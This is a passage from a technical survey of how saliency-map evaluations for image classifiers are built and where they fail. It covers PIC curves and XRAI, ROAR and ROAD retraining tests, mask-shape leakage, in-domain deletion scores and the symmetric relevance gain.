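XRAI has the largest area in three of the four columns, leading Grad-CAM by 0.017 on Inception SIC but by only 0.001 and 0.003 in the other two. In the fourth column, ResNet50 SIC, Grad-CAM leads by 0.011, which contradicts the claim in the caption to the plotted curves that XRAI outperforms all other methods. The paper reports neither the number of photographs nor any error bars, so these results can't establish whether XRAI or Grad-CAM is better.

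Both methods score much higher than IG. XRAI groups the attributions from IG with black and white baselines into regions, which raises the area by 0.093 to 0.174. Using both baselines instead of black alone raises IG's own area by 0.052 to 0.071. IG with four random baselines scores higher than IG with black and white baselines in three columns.

*XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions* takes the random order's poor result as evidence that the classifier's performance depends on the restored pixels rather than the blurred background. This seems right, but some of the other low scores are harder to interpret. The edge detector doesn't use the classifier, yet it beats both the plain gradient and IG with a black baseline on ResNet50 AIC. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, does worse than a random order on ResNet50. Either it ranks the pixels very badly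 or its bokeh images compress poorly, and the areas under the curves alone don't show which.

### Whether agreement with localisation validates the curves

Kapishnikov and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched object outlines in a segmented set of ImageNet photographs. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a random pixel inside the object ranks above a random pixel outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. XRAI scored 0.836 and Grad-CAM 0.742. IG scored 0.729 with black and white baselines, 0.710 with a black baseline alone, and 0.709 with four random baselines. XRAI also did best on the other two measures, F1 and mean absolute error.

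"XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions" describes the localisation rankings as similar to those from the curves and concludes that the curves can replace a localisation test when a dataset has no outlines. The rankings agree only broadly. Random baselines give the best IG result in three of the four columns for the curves, but the worst AUC in the localisation test. XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM is also much larger in localisation, at 0.094.

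Even perfect agreement with localisation wouldn't show that the curves measure faithfulness. Constant agreement would be a reason for suspicion, because a test of faithfulness should disagree with localisation whenever a model uses the background, as with the snow in the husky example.

The five maps in the localisation test also fall into two groups. XRAI and Grad-CAM mark connected regions, while the three versions of IG mark scattered pixels. Objects are connected regions too, and any measure that favours connected regions would rank the two groups in the same order, whether or not the maps were faithful.

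In later work by much of the same team, the two tests ranked methods differently. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, ran both on 5,000 photographs from another collection, Open Images. Grad-CAM localised objects worse than an edge detector (AUC 0.474 against 0.606) but had a larger area under the SIC curve (0.662 against 0.537). This is evidence against using the curves as a substitute for localisation tests. It is also weak evidence that the curves measure faithfulness, because Grad-CAM uses the classifier and the edge detector does not.

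In the same paper, the researchers compared saliency maps with annotations on 165 retina images used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. With a black baseline, XRAI scored 0.793 and plain IG 0.833. The researchers suggest that sparser attributions may suit these images better. XRAI's large localisation lead on ImageNet may therefore depend partly on what the annotators outlined.

### Whether the file-size axis favours XRAI

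XRAI and the curves come from the same authors. The curves favour maps like XRAI's because XRAI restores whole segments, and a few sharp patches on a blurred background compress better than thousands of scattered pixels. The two methods at the top of the table both mark connected regions, while the maps below them consist of scattered pixels or thin lines. The large gap between the two groups could reflect better rankings, smaller files or both.

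A random pixel order can't distinguish between these explanations, because its masks are as scattered as possible. A better control would rank XRAI's own segments at random. The resulting masks would compress about as well as XRAI's but contain no information about the classifier. If they scored close to 0.7, the shape of the masks would account for most of XRAI's result. Plotting the same runs against area would also help, but the XRAI paper includes neither check.

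XRAI and these curves were introduced in the same paper, but the case for XRAI is stronger than that suggests. Grad-CAM, which came from another group, scores about as well as XRAI, so the curves don't favor only XRAI. XRAI also ranks segments by attribution per unit of area, whereas a method designed specifically to score well on these curves would rank them by attribution per added byte.

The 2021 paper, which introduced Guided IG, adds evidence on both sides. Guided IG bends the path from the baseline to the image to avoid steep gradients on irrelevant pixels. The paper tested XRAI with attributions from both standard IG and Guided IG. The table gives the areas under the SIC curves, using black and white baselines and the version of Guided IG whose path meets the straight path at 40 fixed points.

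| Method | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet | ResNet on Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Guided IG | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with Guided IG | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |

Replacing IG with Guided IG inside XRAI raises the area under the curve by 0.016 to 0.023. The segments stay the same, so the curves depend on the quality of the attributions as well as the shape of the masks. But switching from IG to XRAI with IG raises the area by 0.149 to 0.269, roughly ten times as much. The objection about file size concerns this larger gain, and neither paper shows how much of it comes from compression.

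These results also don't settle whether XRAI or Grad-CAM is better. Grad-CAM does better than XRAI with IG on all three ImageNet networks, by 0.003 to 0.020, but worse on Open Images, by 0.181.

### Later versions of the curves

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues reported SIC without AIC and described no change to the procedure. Yang and colleagues replaced the measure on the horizontal axis with MS-SSIM, a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the bokeh image looks to the original at several scales. They chose it because it spreads the bokeh images more evenly over the bins, which gives smoother curves.

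They changed only the axis, so their results show how much it matters. On 11 networks, they compared IG, Guided IG and Blur IG, which follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one. With file size on the axis, Blur IG had the largest area under both the AIC and SIC curves on every network. With MS-SSIM, Guided IG had the largest area under both curves on every network, and Blur IG fell from first to last on ResNet50.

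Yang and colleagues also introduced a method along with their metric. The method, IDGI, can be added to any version of IG and keeps only the part of each step along the path that changes the class score. It improved all three methods on both axes, so the claim that IDGI helps doesn't depend on their new axis.

*Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (2022) replaces file size with the entropy of the greyscale bokeh image. If this means the usual entropy of the histogram of grey levels, it depends only on how often each shade occurs, not where. Scattered pixels would then add no more entropy than a connected region with the same shades, so the measure would no longer correct for graininess as Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted.

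Two other adaptations change the output that the curve tracks. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) plots the classifier's uncertainty against file size as the test reveals the pixels that reduce it most. *DEX-AR* (2026) applies the curves to models that answer questions about images in text. It records perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the correct answer, and rescales the file size:

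$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H(\text{partly revealed}) - H(\text{obscured})}{H(\text{original}) - H(\text{obscured})}$$

where $H$ is the compressed size. Every image then starts at 0 and ends at 1. In the 2019 version, the starting point depends on how well the blurred photograph compresses, so it differs between photographs.

Areas under the curve from different implementations are not comparable, even when the metric has the same name. For IG with a black baseline on ResNet50, the SIC area is 0.515 in the XRAI paper and 0.077 in the paper by Yang and colleagues. Differences in the blur, the bins or the choice of photographs could all contribute, but the cause is hard to find because the XRAI paper doesn't report all its settings.

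### Five tests side by side

PICs are most similar to the insertion score, but the two can rank maps differently. *BEE* (2024), which selects a baseline image to suit each metric, found that one type of baseline scored best on insertion and another on SIC. The table compares both metrics with the other removal tests described so far. Region perturbation is the version of Pixel-Flipping that Samek and colleagues developed for photographs.

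| Test | Unit | Order | Replacement value | Horizontal axis | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping (2015) | single pixels | removes highest scores first; other runs start with scores near zero or the most negative | pixel value × −1 | pixels flipped | prediction for the true class |
| Region perturbation (2015) | 9 × 9 windows | removes most relevant first | uniform random noise | windows removed, up to 100 | class score |
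| Deletion (2018) | pixels, a fixed number per step | removes most important first | zero after preprocessing, close to grey | share of pixels removed | probability of the predicted class |
| Insertion (2018) | pixels, a fixed number per step | restores most important first | blur | share of pixels restored | probability of the predicted class |
| PIC (2019) | top $k$ per cent of pixels | restores most important first | blur | compressed size relative to the original | accuracy (AIC), or softmax relative to the original (SIC) |

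## How unfamiliar images and mask shapes distort the scores, 2019 to 2024

Removal tests show a classifier out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the ones it was trained on, such as photographs with grey holes, patches of noise or sharp areas surrounded by blur. The class score may fall because the image has lost evidence for the class or because the image is unfamiliar, and the curve looks the same in both cases. Unfamiliar images can also produce scores that are too high. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite a digit classifier that could assign 91% confidence to an image of pure noise.

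Unfamiliarity can change how maps rank, because different maps remove areas of different shapes and their curves don't all drop by the same amount. Suppose map P's top pixels hold evidence worth 0.4 of the class score, and the odd look of the altered picture lowers the score by another 0.05. Map Q's top pixels hold evidence worth 0.3, but removing them leaves a speckled picture, which lowers the score by another 0.3. The score falls by 0.45 for P and by 0.6 for Q, so Q ranks higher although P's pixels hold more evidence.

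### Isolated pixels and connected ones

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* compares six attribution methods with a random pixel order on ImageNet photographs. Early in the run, removing random pixels lowered VGG-16's score faster than removing the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest, although a random order should lower the score most slowly. The effect faded as more pixels were removed. The three methods that did best (the plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation) all mark isolated pixels, as a random order does, while the other three, including Grad-CAM, mark adjacent pixels.

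A second experiment in the study masks scattered pixels, choosing $n$ at random from the $N$ that Grad-CAM ranks highest, where $N$ is between 15,000 and 30,000. On average, a share $n/N$ of the masked pixels is also in Grad-CAM's top $n$. For example, when 7,500 of the top 15,000 pixels are masked, only about half of them are in Grad-CAM's top 7,500.

This choice of pixels lowered the score faster than Grad-CAM's own order did, even though it is worse by Grad-CAM's ranking. The difference was largest when about half of the $N$ pixels had been removed. It also lowered the score faster than random pixels from the whole image did, so the pixels' location mattered as well as their isolation.

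The experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from unfamiliarity. Removing scattered pixels damages a larger part of the object than removing the same number of connected ones, so some of the faster fall may come from a real loss of evidence. According to the study, region, isolation and number of pixels can't be varied one at a time.

Integrated Gradients (IG) also marks scattered pixels. In the review of explanation methods by Samek and colleagues, its pixel-flipping curve fell fastest at first, then stagnated after the removals produced adversarial examples such as the altered mountain dog. Samek and colleagues attribute such examples to noisy gradients and to the number of pixels, since small effects across 50,176 pixels can add up to a large change in the output. Occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoided this problem, and their curves fell steadily until the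 evidence was gone. All three methods were tested with inpainted gaps, so a fill that looks natural to a person does not prevent the problem.

Qiu and colleagues try to correct the output instead of the image. They multiply the class probability by an "inlier score" between 0 and 1, which estimates how well the altered image fits the training data. If $m$ is the highest similarity between an image's features and the centre of any class, the score is

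$$s = \frac{m(\text{altered}) - m(\text{grey})}{m(\text{original}) - m(\text{grey})}$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. This lowers the weight of a confident answer to a meaningless image, which helps methods such as RISE that average over many masked copies. But a removal test can also suffer from scores that are too low, and multiplying by a number no greater than 1 can't raise them.

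### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made the altered images familiar by training on them. Their test is called ROAR, for "RemOve And Retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image, using a network that is already trained.
2. In every image, replace the top $t$ per cent of pixels with the mean colour.
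3. Train a new network from random initial weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A good map should remove the information any network would need, so lower accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues used values of $t$ from 10 to 90 and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting.

When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still in the images, and the original network's accuracy fell because it couldn't use that information.

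The table gives accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Birdsnap and Food 101 are collections of bird and food photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute a saliency map for each of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps' values at each pixel, while VarGrad takes the variance of the values themselves.

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
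|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random pixels | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods do worse than a random order of pixels on every dataset. Hooker and colleagues write that this holds at every level of removal, but their figures include exceptions. With 10% of the pixels removed from Birdsnap images, guided backpropagation lowers accuracy to 58.47%, while a random order lowers it only to 60.11%.

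The last two rows are harder to explain. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, leaves an accuracy of 83.14% on Food 101, compared with 8.34% for the squared version. Squaring a single map helps only slightly. Hooker and colleagues leave the cause to future work, but observe that the two successful methods seem to remove whole objects, while the others spread the removed pixels over the image.

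The amount of training ROAR requires limits its use. Its experiments trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets (including some for a reverse test that keeps the top pixels), for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, or 120 training runs, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

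### The retrained network is a different network

ROAR uses the accuracy of a new network to draw conclusions about the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the test still works. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't, either the pixels were uninformative or the rest of the image contains the same information.

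The second case can penalise a faithful map. Suppose a network recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, and ROAR removes it from every picture. The new network then learns to recognise the dogs themselves, and its accuracy stays high, so the map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop suddenly once all copies of redundant information are gone, which is why they test several levels of removal. Such a drop would show that the snow was redundant, but not that the original network relied on it.

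Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that the mismatch is possible with an image of two random binary pixels, where the label is the value of the first. If a classifier relies on the second pixel, a faithful map ranks that pixel highest. Removing it leaves the first pixel in place, so a retrained classifier is always right. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest would bring accuracy down to chance, although it contains no information about the classifier. The case is extreme, since a classifier relying on the second pixel would be useless, but the husky network fails in a similar way and could be quite accurate.

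Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data has a related weakness. They generated data with 16 features that all shared a common source of noise, but only four features contained a signal about the label. They then removed the 12 features without signal first, which they regarded as the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but held with retraining until all 12 were gone. They concluded that ROAR had correctly identified a bad ranking.

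But a linear model can use features that contain only noise to cancel the noise in the others, and the least-squares fit they used generally gives such features non-zero weights. The quick fall without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 features. After retraining, the new model could cancel the noise with the four remaining features. ROAR measures how much information about the label a map removes from the dataset, which can differ from what the model used.

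### Class information in the shape of the mask

Retraining causes another problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed in detail in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). A new network can learn to recognise the class from the outline of the removed area, such as the bird-shaped hole left by removing the pixels of a map that marks a bird precisely.

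On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network trained only on masks from the SmoothGrad version of IG reached almost 80% accuracy. The masks marked each pixel as removed or kept and contained no image content. A network trained on the full images reached 85%.

Their theoretical argument uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. The information that the image and the mask together provide about the class can be added up in either order:

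$$I(C; M) + I(C; x' \mid M) = I(C; x') + I(C; M \mid x')$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(C; x') = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

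In the paper's example, an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the class is the side it is on. A good map marks the object, and the test covers it with a flat grey that occurs nowhere else. Once the mask is known, the remaining pixels add no information about the class, so the first term is 0 bits. The mask reveals the side, which is 1 bit. The grey area shows exactly where the mask is, so the mitigator is 0 bits. The total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, and the retrained network can always predict the class correctly even though the object is gone.

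If the fill blends perfectly into the background, a network can't locate the hole from the altered image. The mask would then still add 1 bit, so the mitigator is 1. The total is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and accuracy falls to chance, as it should. The remedy is to hide the mask so that a network can't tell which pixels are original.

Leakage also helps explain why the order of removal can reverse a ranking. It raises the accuracy of retrained networks, which counts against a map when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF) and in its favour when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). With a constant fill, the SmoothGrad version of IG, whose masks alone gave almost 80% accuracy, came last under MoRF and first under LeRF among the four IG variants that Rong and colleagues plot.

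### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Their replacement for the constant colour is *noisy linear imputation*. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}\right) + \tfrac{1}{12}\left(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}\right)$$

The weights add up to 1. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each appears in the other's equation, so the method solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

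For example, take four columns of pixels with brightness 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and remove one pixel $u$ from the second column and the pixel $v$ beside it from the third. The equations are

$$u = 0.2 + \tfrac{v}{6}, \qquad v = 0.55 + \tfrac{u}{6}$$

and their solution is $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.6$, the original values. The method fills a smooth gradient so well that nothing is missing from it except for the added noise. That hides the mask, but it also means that removing scattered pixels from a smooth area hardly removes any information.

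Rong and colleagues trained a small network to detect which pixels were filled in. The network made almost no mistakes with a constant fill and many more with their own filling method. They then ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different set-ups and measured how well the rankings agreed using a correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear imputation |
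|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, the ranking is nearly the same whether or not the network is retrained. Rong and colleagues therefore leave out retraining and call the resulting test ROAD, for "RemOve And Debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Their experiments on Food-101, with over 1,000 newly trained networks, also supported the findings.

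Because ROAD leaves out retraining, it also avoids the problem with the husky by testing the original network. The filled images may still be unfamiliar to that network, but the close agreement with retrained networks suggests that this has little effect on the ranking, at least for these eight methods, which are all variants of IG or guided backpropagation.

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may account for much of the earlier disagreement between the two orders. It can't account for all of it, because the orders disagreed just as much without retraining, when no network could learn the masks. Unfamiliar images probably contributed in that case, and the new fill reduces both problems. A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves considerable disagreement, some of which may be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being good at finding the most important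 ones.

### The advantage of connected masks after retraining

Song and colleagues found that ROAR and ROAD also depend on how connected the removed pixels are. They started with two masks that contain no information about the classifier: random single pixels and a random rectangle of the same area. The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
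|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can infer isolated missing pixels from their neighbours but not what a large rectangle covered, so removing rectangles lowers its score more. The Unified Study did not retrain the network, and there removing isolated pixels lowered the score faster.

This casts doubt on part of ROAR's ranking. Its top-ranked methods appeared to remove whole objects, but Hooker and colleagues compared them only with random single pixels and an edge detector, whose masks consist of dots and thin lines. Random rectangles would have been a harder test. Their reverse test fits this explanation. Networks trained on only the 10% of ImageNet pixels that VarGrad ranked highest reached 53.38% accuracy, against 63.60% for a random 10%. If VarGrad keeps a compact area, it discards most of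 the scene, whereas random pixels still give a rough view of all of it.

Song and colleagues then blurred the saliency maps, which makes the removed areas more connected. Across three datasets, nine maps and three levels of removal, a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about what the network used. They conclude that a better score alone is not evidence of a more informative map.

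Their conclusion is right, but the blurring experiment is weaker evidence for it than the random rectangle. Blurring may really improve the ranking, because it can make existing information more useful by averaging out errors in single pixels, as XRAI tries to do with regions. The random rectangle can't improve the ranking this way, because it never contained any information about the network. XRAI's regions are connected by design, so retraining could favour its maps for their shape alone, while a test with a constant fill and no retraining could count against them.

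### Training the network to expect missing patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, make removal familiar to the network without letting the saliency map influence the training. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) removes only one patch at a time. They first fine-tune the network on ImageNet with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images, leaving the other half intact so that whole images remain familiar too. They then divide each test image into a grid of patches and compare the sum of the attributions in each patch with the fall in the class's logit when that patch alone is missing.

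The score is the rank correlation between the patches' sums in the map and the drops in the logit when each patch is removed, averaged over the images. Suppose a map gives four patches the sums 5, 3, 1 and 0, and removing each one lowers the logit by 4, 1, 2 and 0. The map swaps the second and third patches, so the correlation is 0.8 rather than the 1 a perfect order would give.

The patch removed during training is chosen at random, so the mask carries no information about the class and $I(C; M)$ is exactly zero. The same fine-tuned network is used for every attribution method, whereas ROAR trains separate networks for each one. The score depends only on ranks, so doubling all of a network's logits does not change it. Scores can therefore be compared between networks, unlike in the deletion test.

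Fine-tuning hardly affects ordinary accuracy, which rose from 76.12% to 76.92% for ResNet-50. When the researchers removed the grid patch that accuracy depended on most, accuracy was 41.94% before fine-tuning and 53.97% after. Fine-tuning reduced the drop from 34 percentage points to 23. The unfamiliar hole may have caused roughly a third of the original drop, though the network may also have learned to make more use of the other patches.

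Hesse and colleagues report that signed attributions often do better than absolute values on their test, IDSDS, whereas in ROAR squaring the values helped every basic method. The two tests may disagree because they measure different things. Evidence against a class is still informative, so removing it in ROAR can lower the accuracy of the retrained network. In IDSDS, removing the same evidence raises the logit, so a map needs the negative sign to rank the patch correctly.

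The test still requires fine-tuning, which slightly changes the network being evaluated and took about seven hours for a ResNet-50 on the hardware used. It can't evaluate the order of pixels within a patch, although using 64 patches instead of 16 gave similar rankings. More seriously, it never removes two patches together. If either of two goldfish is enough for the classifier, removing one barely changes the logit, so both appear unimportant.

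IDSDS also favours one kind of explanation. An occlusion map that covers the same patches with the same value, and records the same drop in the logit, would score a perfect 1 by definition. The score therefore measures agreement with one kind of occlusion, although the covered patches are no longer unfamiliar to the model. Hesse and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that every explanation simplifies the model and that no single degree of simplification is correct.

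### Removing whole parts of synthetic birds

Patches cut across objects, so a patch may contain half a beak and some sky. In the FunnyBirds dataset, Hesse and colleagues instead remove meaningful parts. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing one of these parts never turns it into a valid member of another species. If it did, a change in the output could mean that the network had correctly recognised a different bird.

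According to the 2024 paper, FunnyBirds and IDSDS both use familiar test images, avoid class leakage and allow fair comparisons between networks. Removing a known part is also easier to interpret than removing a square. If a network's output depends on the beak and not on the tail, a faithful map should rank the beak higher.

The limitation is that the birds are synthetic. Evidence in a real photograph does not come in five separate parts, and it includes textures, backgrounds and coincidences that the designers of an artificial dataset may not think of. A method that ranks beaks and tails correctly could still fail when a classifier relies on the background, such as the snow behind a husky.

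## Why tests rank methods differently, and attempts to fix it, 2020 to 2026

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues measured how much the ranking of attribution methods depends on the image, the order in which pixels are removed and the value that replaces them. They used statistics that psychologists use to check questionnaires. A test must give consistent results to be valid, but consistency doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing.

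### Consistency from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods, with an edge detector as a control. Gradient × input and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's average contribution across many combinations of pixels, can give positive or negative values. Gradient sensitivity and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), give only positive values. In each of 10,000 test images, the researchers replaced up to 100 individual pixels, about 10% of the image, with either the mean colour or random colours.

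When the most relevant pixels were removed first (MoRF), gradient × input had the best average AOPC if the mean colour replaced them, and SHAP had the best if random colours did. Sensitivity and deep Taylor decomposition tied when the mean colour was used, but sensitivity was ahead with random colours.

They then ranked the methods separately on every image and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

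$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. The highest alpha in any set-up was 0.48, for MoRF with the mean colour after 100 removals, so rankings from different images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. Leaving out the edge detector, which consistently did badly under MoRF, lowered alpha to 0.37. Also replacing the mean colour with random colours lowered it to 0.13. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

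This is a bigger problem for judging single maps than for comparing methods. With 10,000 images, the average scores had very narrow confidence intervals, so the average ranking is well determined for any one set-up. But a developer examining one image can't assume that the method with the best average produced the best map for that image. Some of the variation may also be real, because a method can suit some images better than others.

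Tomsett and colleagues also found that, for every method, images with a high AOPC under MoRF tended to have a high AOPC when the test removed the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. If map quality were the main influence, the correlations should be negative, because a high AOPC is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF. A likely explanation is that some images lose their class score easily whichever pixels the test removes, so a raw score partly measures how fragile the image is.

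They used one network and one dataset, and write that their results show such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Why the two orders can give opposite rankings

Under LeRF, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest and gradient × input ranked last, almost the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so its success is a reason to be cautious about LeRF scores.

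Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, edge-like maps give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Second, the same maps do badly under MoRF because painting an edge with the mean colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible. They did better under MoRF with random colours, which destroy edges more thoroughly.

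The second cause is negative evidence, which LeRF removes first if the values are signed. Removing it should raise the class score, but the network classified 59% of the test images with a confidence above 0.99, so the score had almost no room to rise. Gradient × input and SHAP did worse than a random order under LeRF on the full test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

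### Measuring the effect of the replacement alone

Blücher and colleagues, whose example of three methods changing places appeared earlier, looked for a property of the test that would predict which ranking it gives. They chose the result of removing superpixels in random order, which they call the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score:

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathrm{AUC}(\pi)\right]$$

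Here $\pi$ is a random order and $\mathrm{AUC}(\pi)$ is the area under its class-probability curve. A high score means the network still predicts the original class when much of the image is missing. Blücher and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's outputs on the altered images are reliable.

They track confidence in the original class because the network can have high confidence in a different one. Filling gaps with pieces of another photograph can produce high confidence in that photograph's class, and a pattern of blank patches can produce high confidence in a checkerboard.

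The results show that people are poor judges of which replacements will confuse a network. Two ResNet50 networks reacted very differently to blank patches. The one with more modern training, which included heavily altered images, had learned to ignore them. Patches from real training photographs looked natural but lowered the score steeply, because their content did not fit the rest of the image.

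Inpainting with a diffusion model gave the highest R-OMS scores. On a vision transformer, it produced scores and internal features close to those from leaving the patches out. This is a good argument for diffusion, since leaving a patch out adds no false content.

A high R-OMS score doesn't guarantee a good replacement. Putting back the original pixels would give the highest score but remove nothing. A diffusion model could come close to this if it redrew the missing half of a dog from the visible half. The comparison with the transformer, which covers only one network, suggests that this effect isn't large.

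To see how the score relates to rankings, Blücher and colleagues built 40 set-ups from five replacements, four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two ResNet50 networks. In each set-up, they ranked six versions of standard attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 set-ups gave 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF, so someone could promote a method by picking a set-up in which it did well.

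MoRF rankings agreed with one another when R-OMS was high, while LeRF rankings agreed best when it was low to medium. This is because the replacement limits how far a good map's curve can be from a random one. If a replacement destroys the class score quickly even when pixels are removed in a random order, all the MoRF curves drop quickly, and a good map can hardly do better than a random one. Under LeRF, a good map can still stay well above the random curve with the same replacement. A mild replacement has the opposite effect. The average gap between the methods' curves rose with R-OMS under MoRF (a correlation of 0.88) and fell under LeRF (−0.92).

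### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues therefore measure each order against the random one and add the two gains together. Let $A_{\text{MoRF}}$ and $A_{\text{LeRF}}$ be the areas under the two class-probability curves. The gains are

$$\mathrm{MRG} = \text{R-OMS} - A_{\text{MoRF}}, \qquad \mathrm{LRG} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - \text{R-OMS}$$

and their sum is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

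$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{MRG} + \mathrm{LRG} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$$

Higher is better for all three measures, and a random map scores zero on average. In the running example, map A has a mean score of 0.32 under MoRF and 0.68 under LeRF. If a random order gives 0.55, the gains are 0.23 for MoRF and 0.13 for LeRF, and SRG is 0.36. A milder pixel replacement that raised all three mean scores by 0.1 would leave SRG unchanged.

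This is essentially the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) from the appendix of the 2015 preprint by Samek and colleagues. Blücher and colleagues note the similarity, and they add an explanation of why the difference should be more stable than either area and a test of whether it is.

Over the 40 set-ups, SRG gave only 7 different rankings, which differed just in the order of neighbouring methods low in the list. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups was 0.0110 for MRG and 0.0128 for LRG, but only 0.0005 for their sum. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so a change of set-up that raises one lowers the other by almost the same amount.

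Two kinds of distortion cancel in the SRG formula. If unfamiliar content lowers the class score by an amount that depends only on how much of the image is missing, it lowers the MoRF and LeRF areas equally, so SRG stays the same. A penalty that depends only on the outline between original and replaced content also cancels over a full run, because the image missing the top $k$ superpixels, from the MoRF run, has the same outline as the image missing everything else, from the LeRF run.

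In practice, though, a few scattered holes in an intact photograph may do more harm than a few scattered islands of pixels in an empty one. If so, the shape of the mask still affects SRG, and maps made of isolated pixels may still get unfair scores.

### What agreement between rankings proves

If a ranking stays the same over 40 set-ups, it doesn't depend on one lucky choice of settings. This doesn't show that the ranking is correct, since listing the methods alphabetically would also give the same order in all 40.

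The number of different rankings is also a rough measure, because three pairs of nearly tied neighbours can produce eight rankings even if every other comparison is stable. The drop from 17 or 23 to 7 may therefore reflect fewer near-ties as well as fewer real contradictions.

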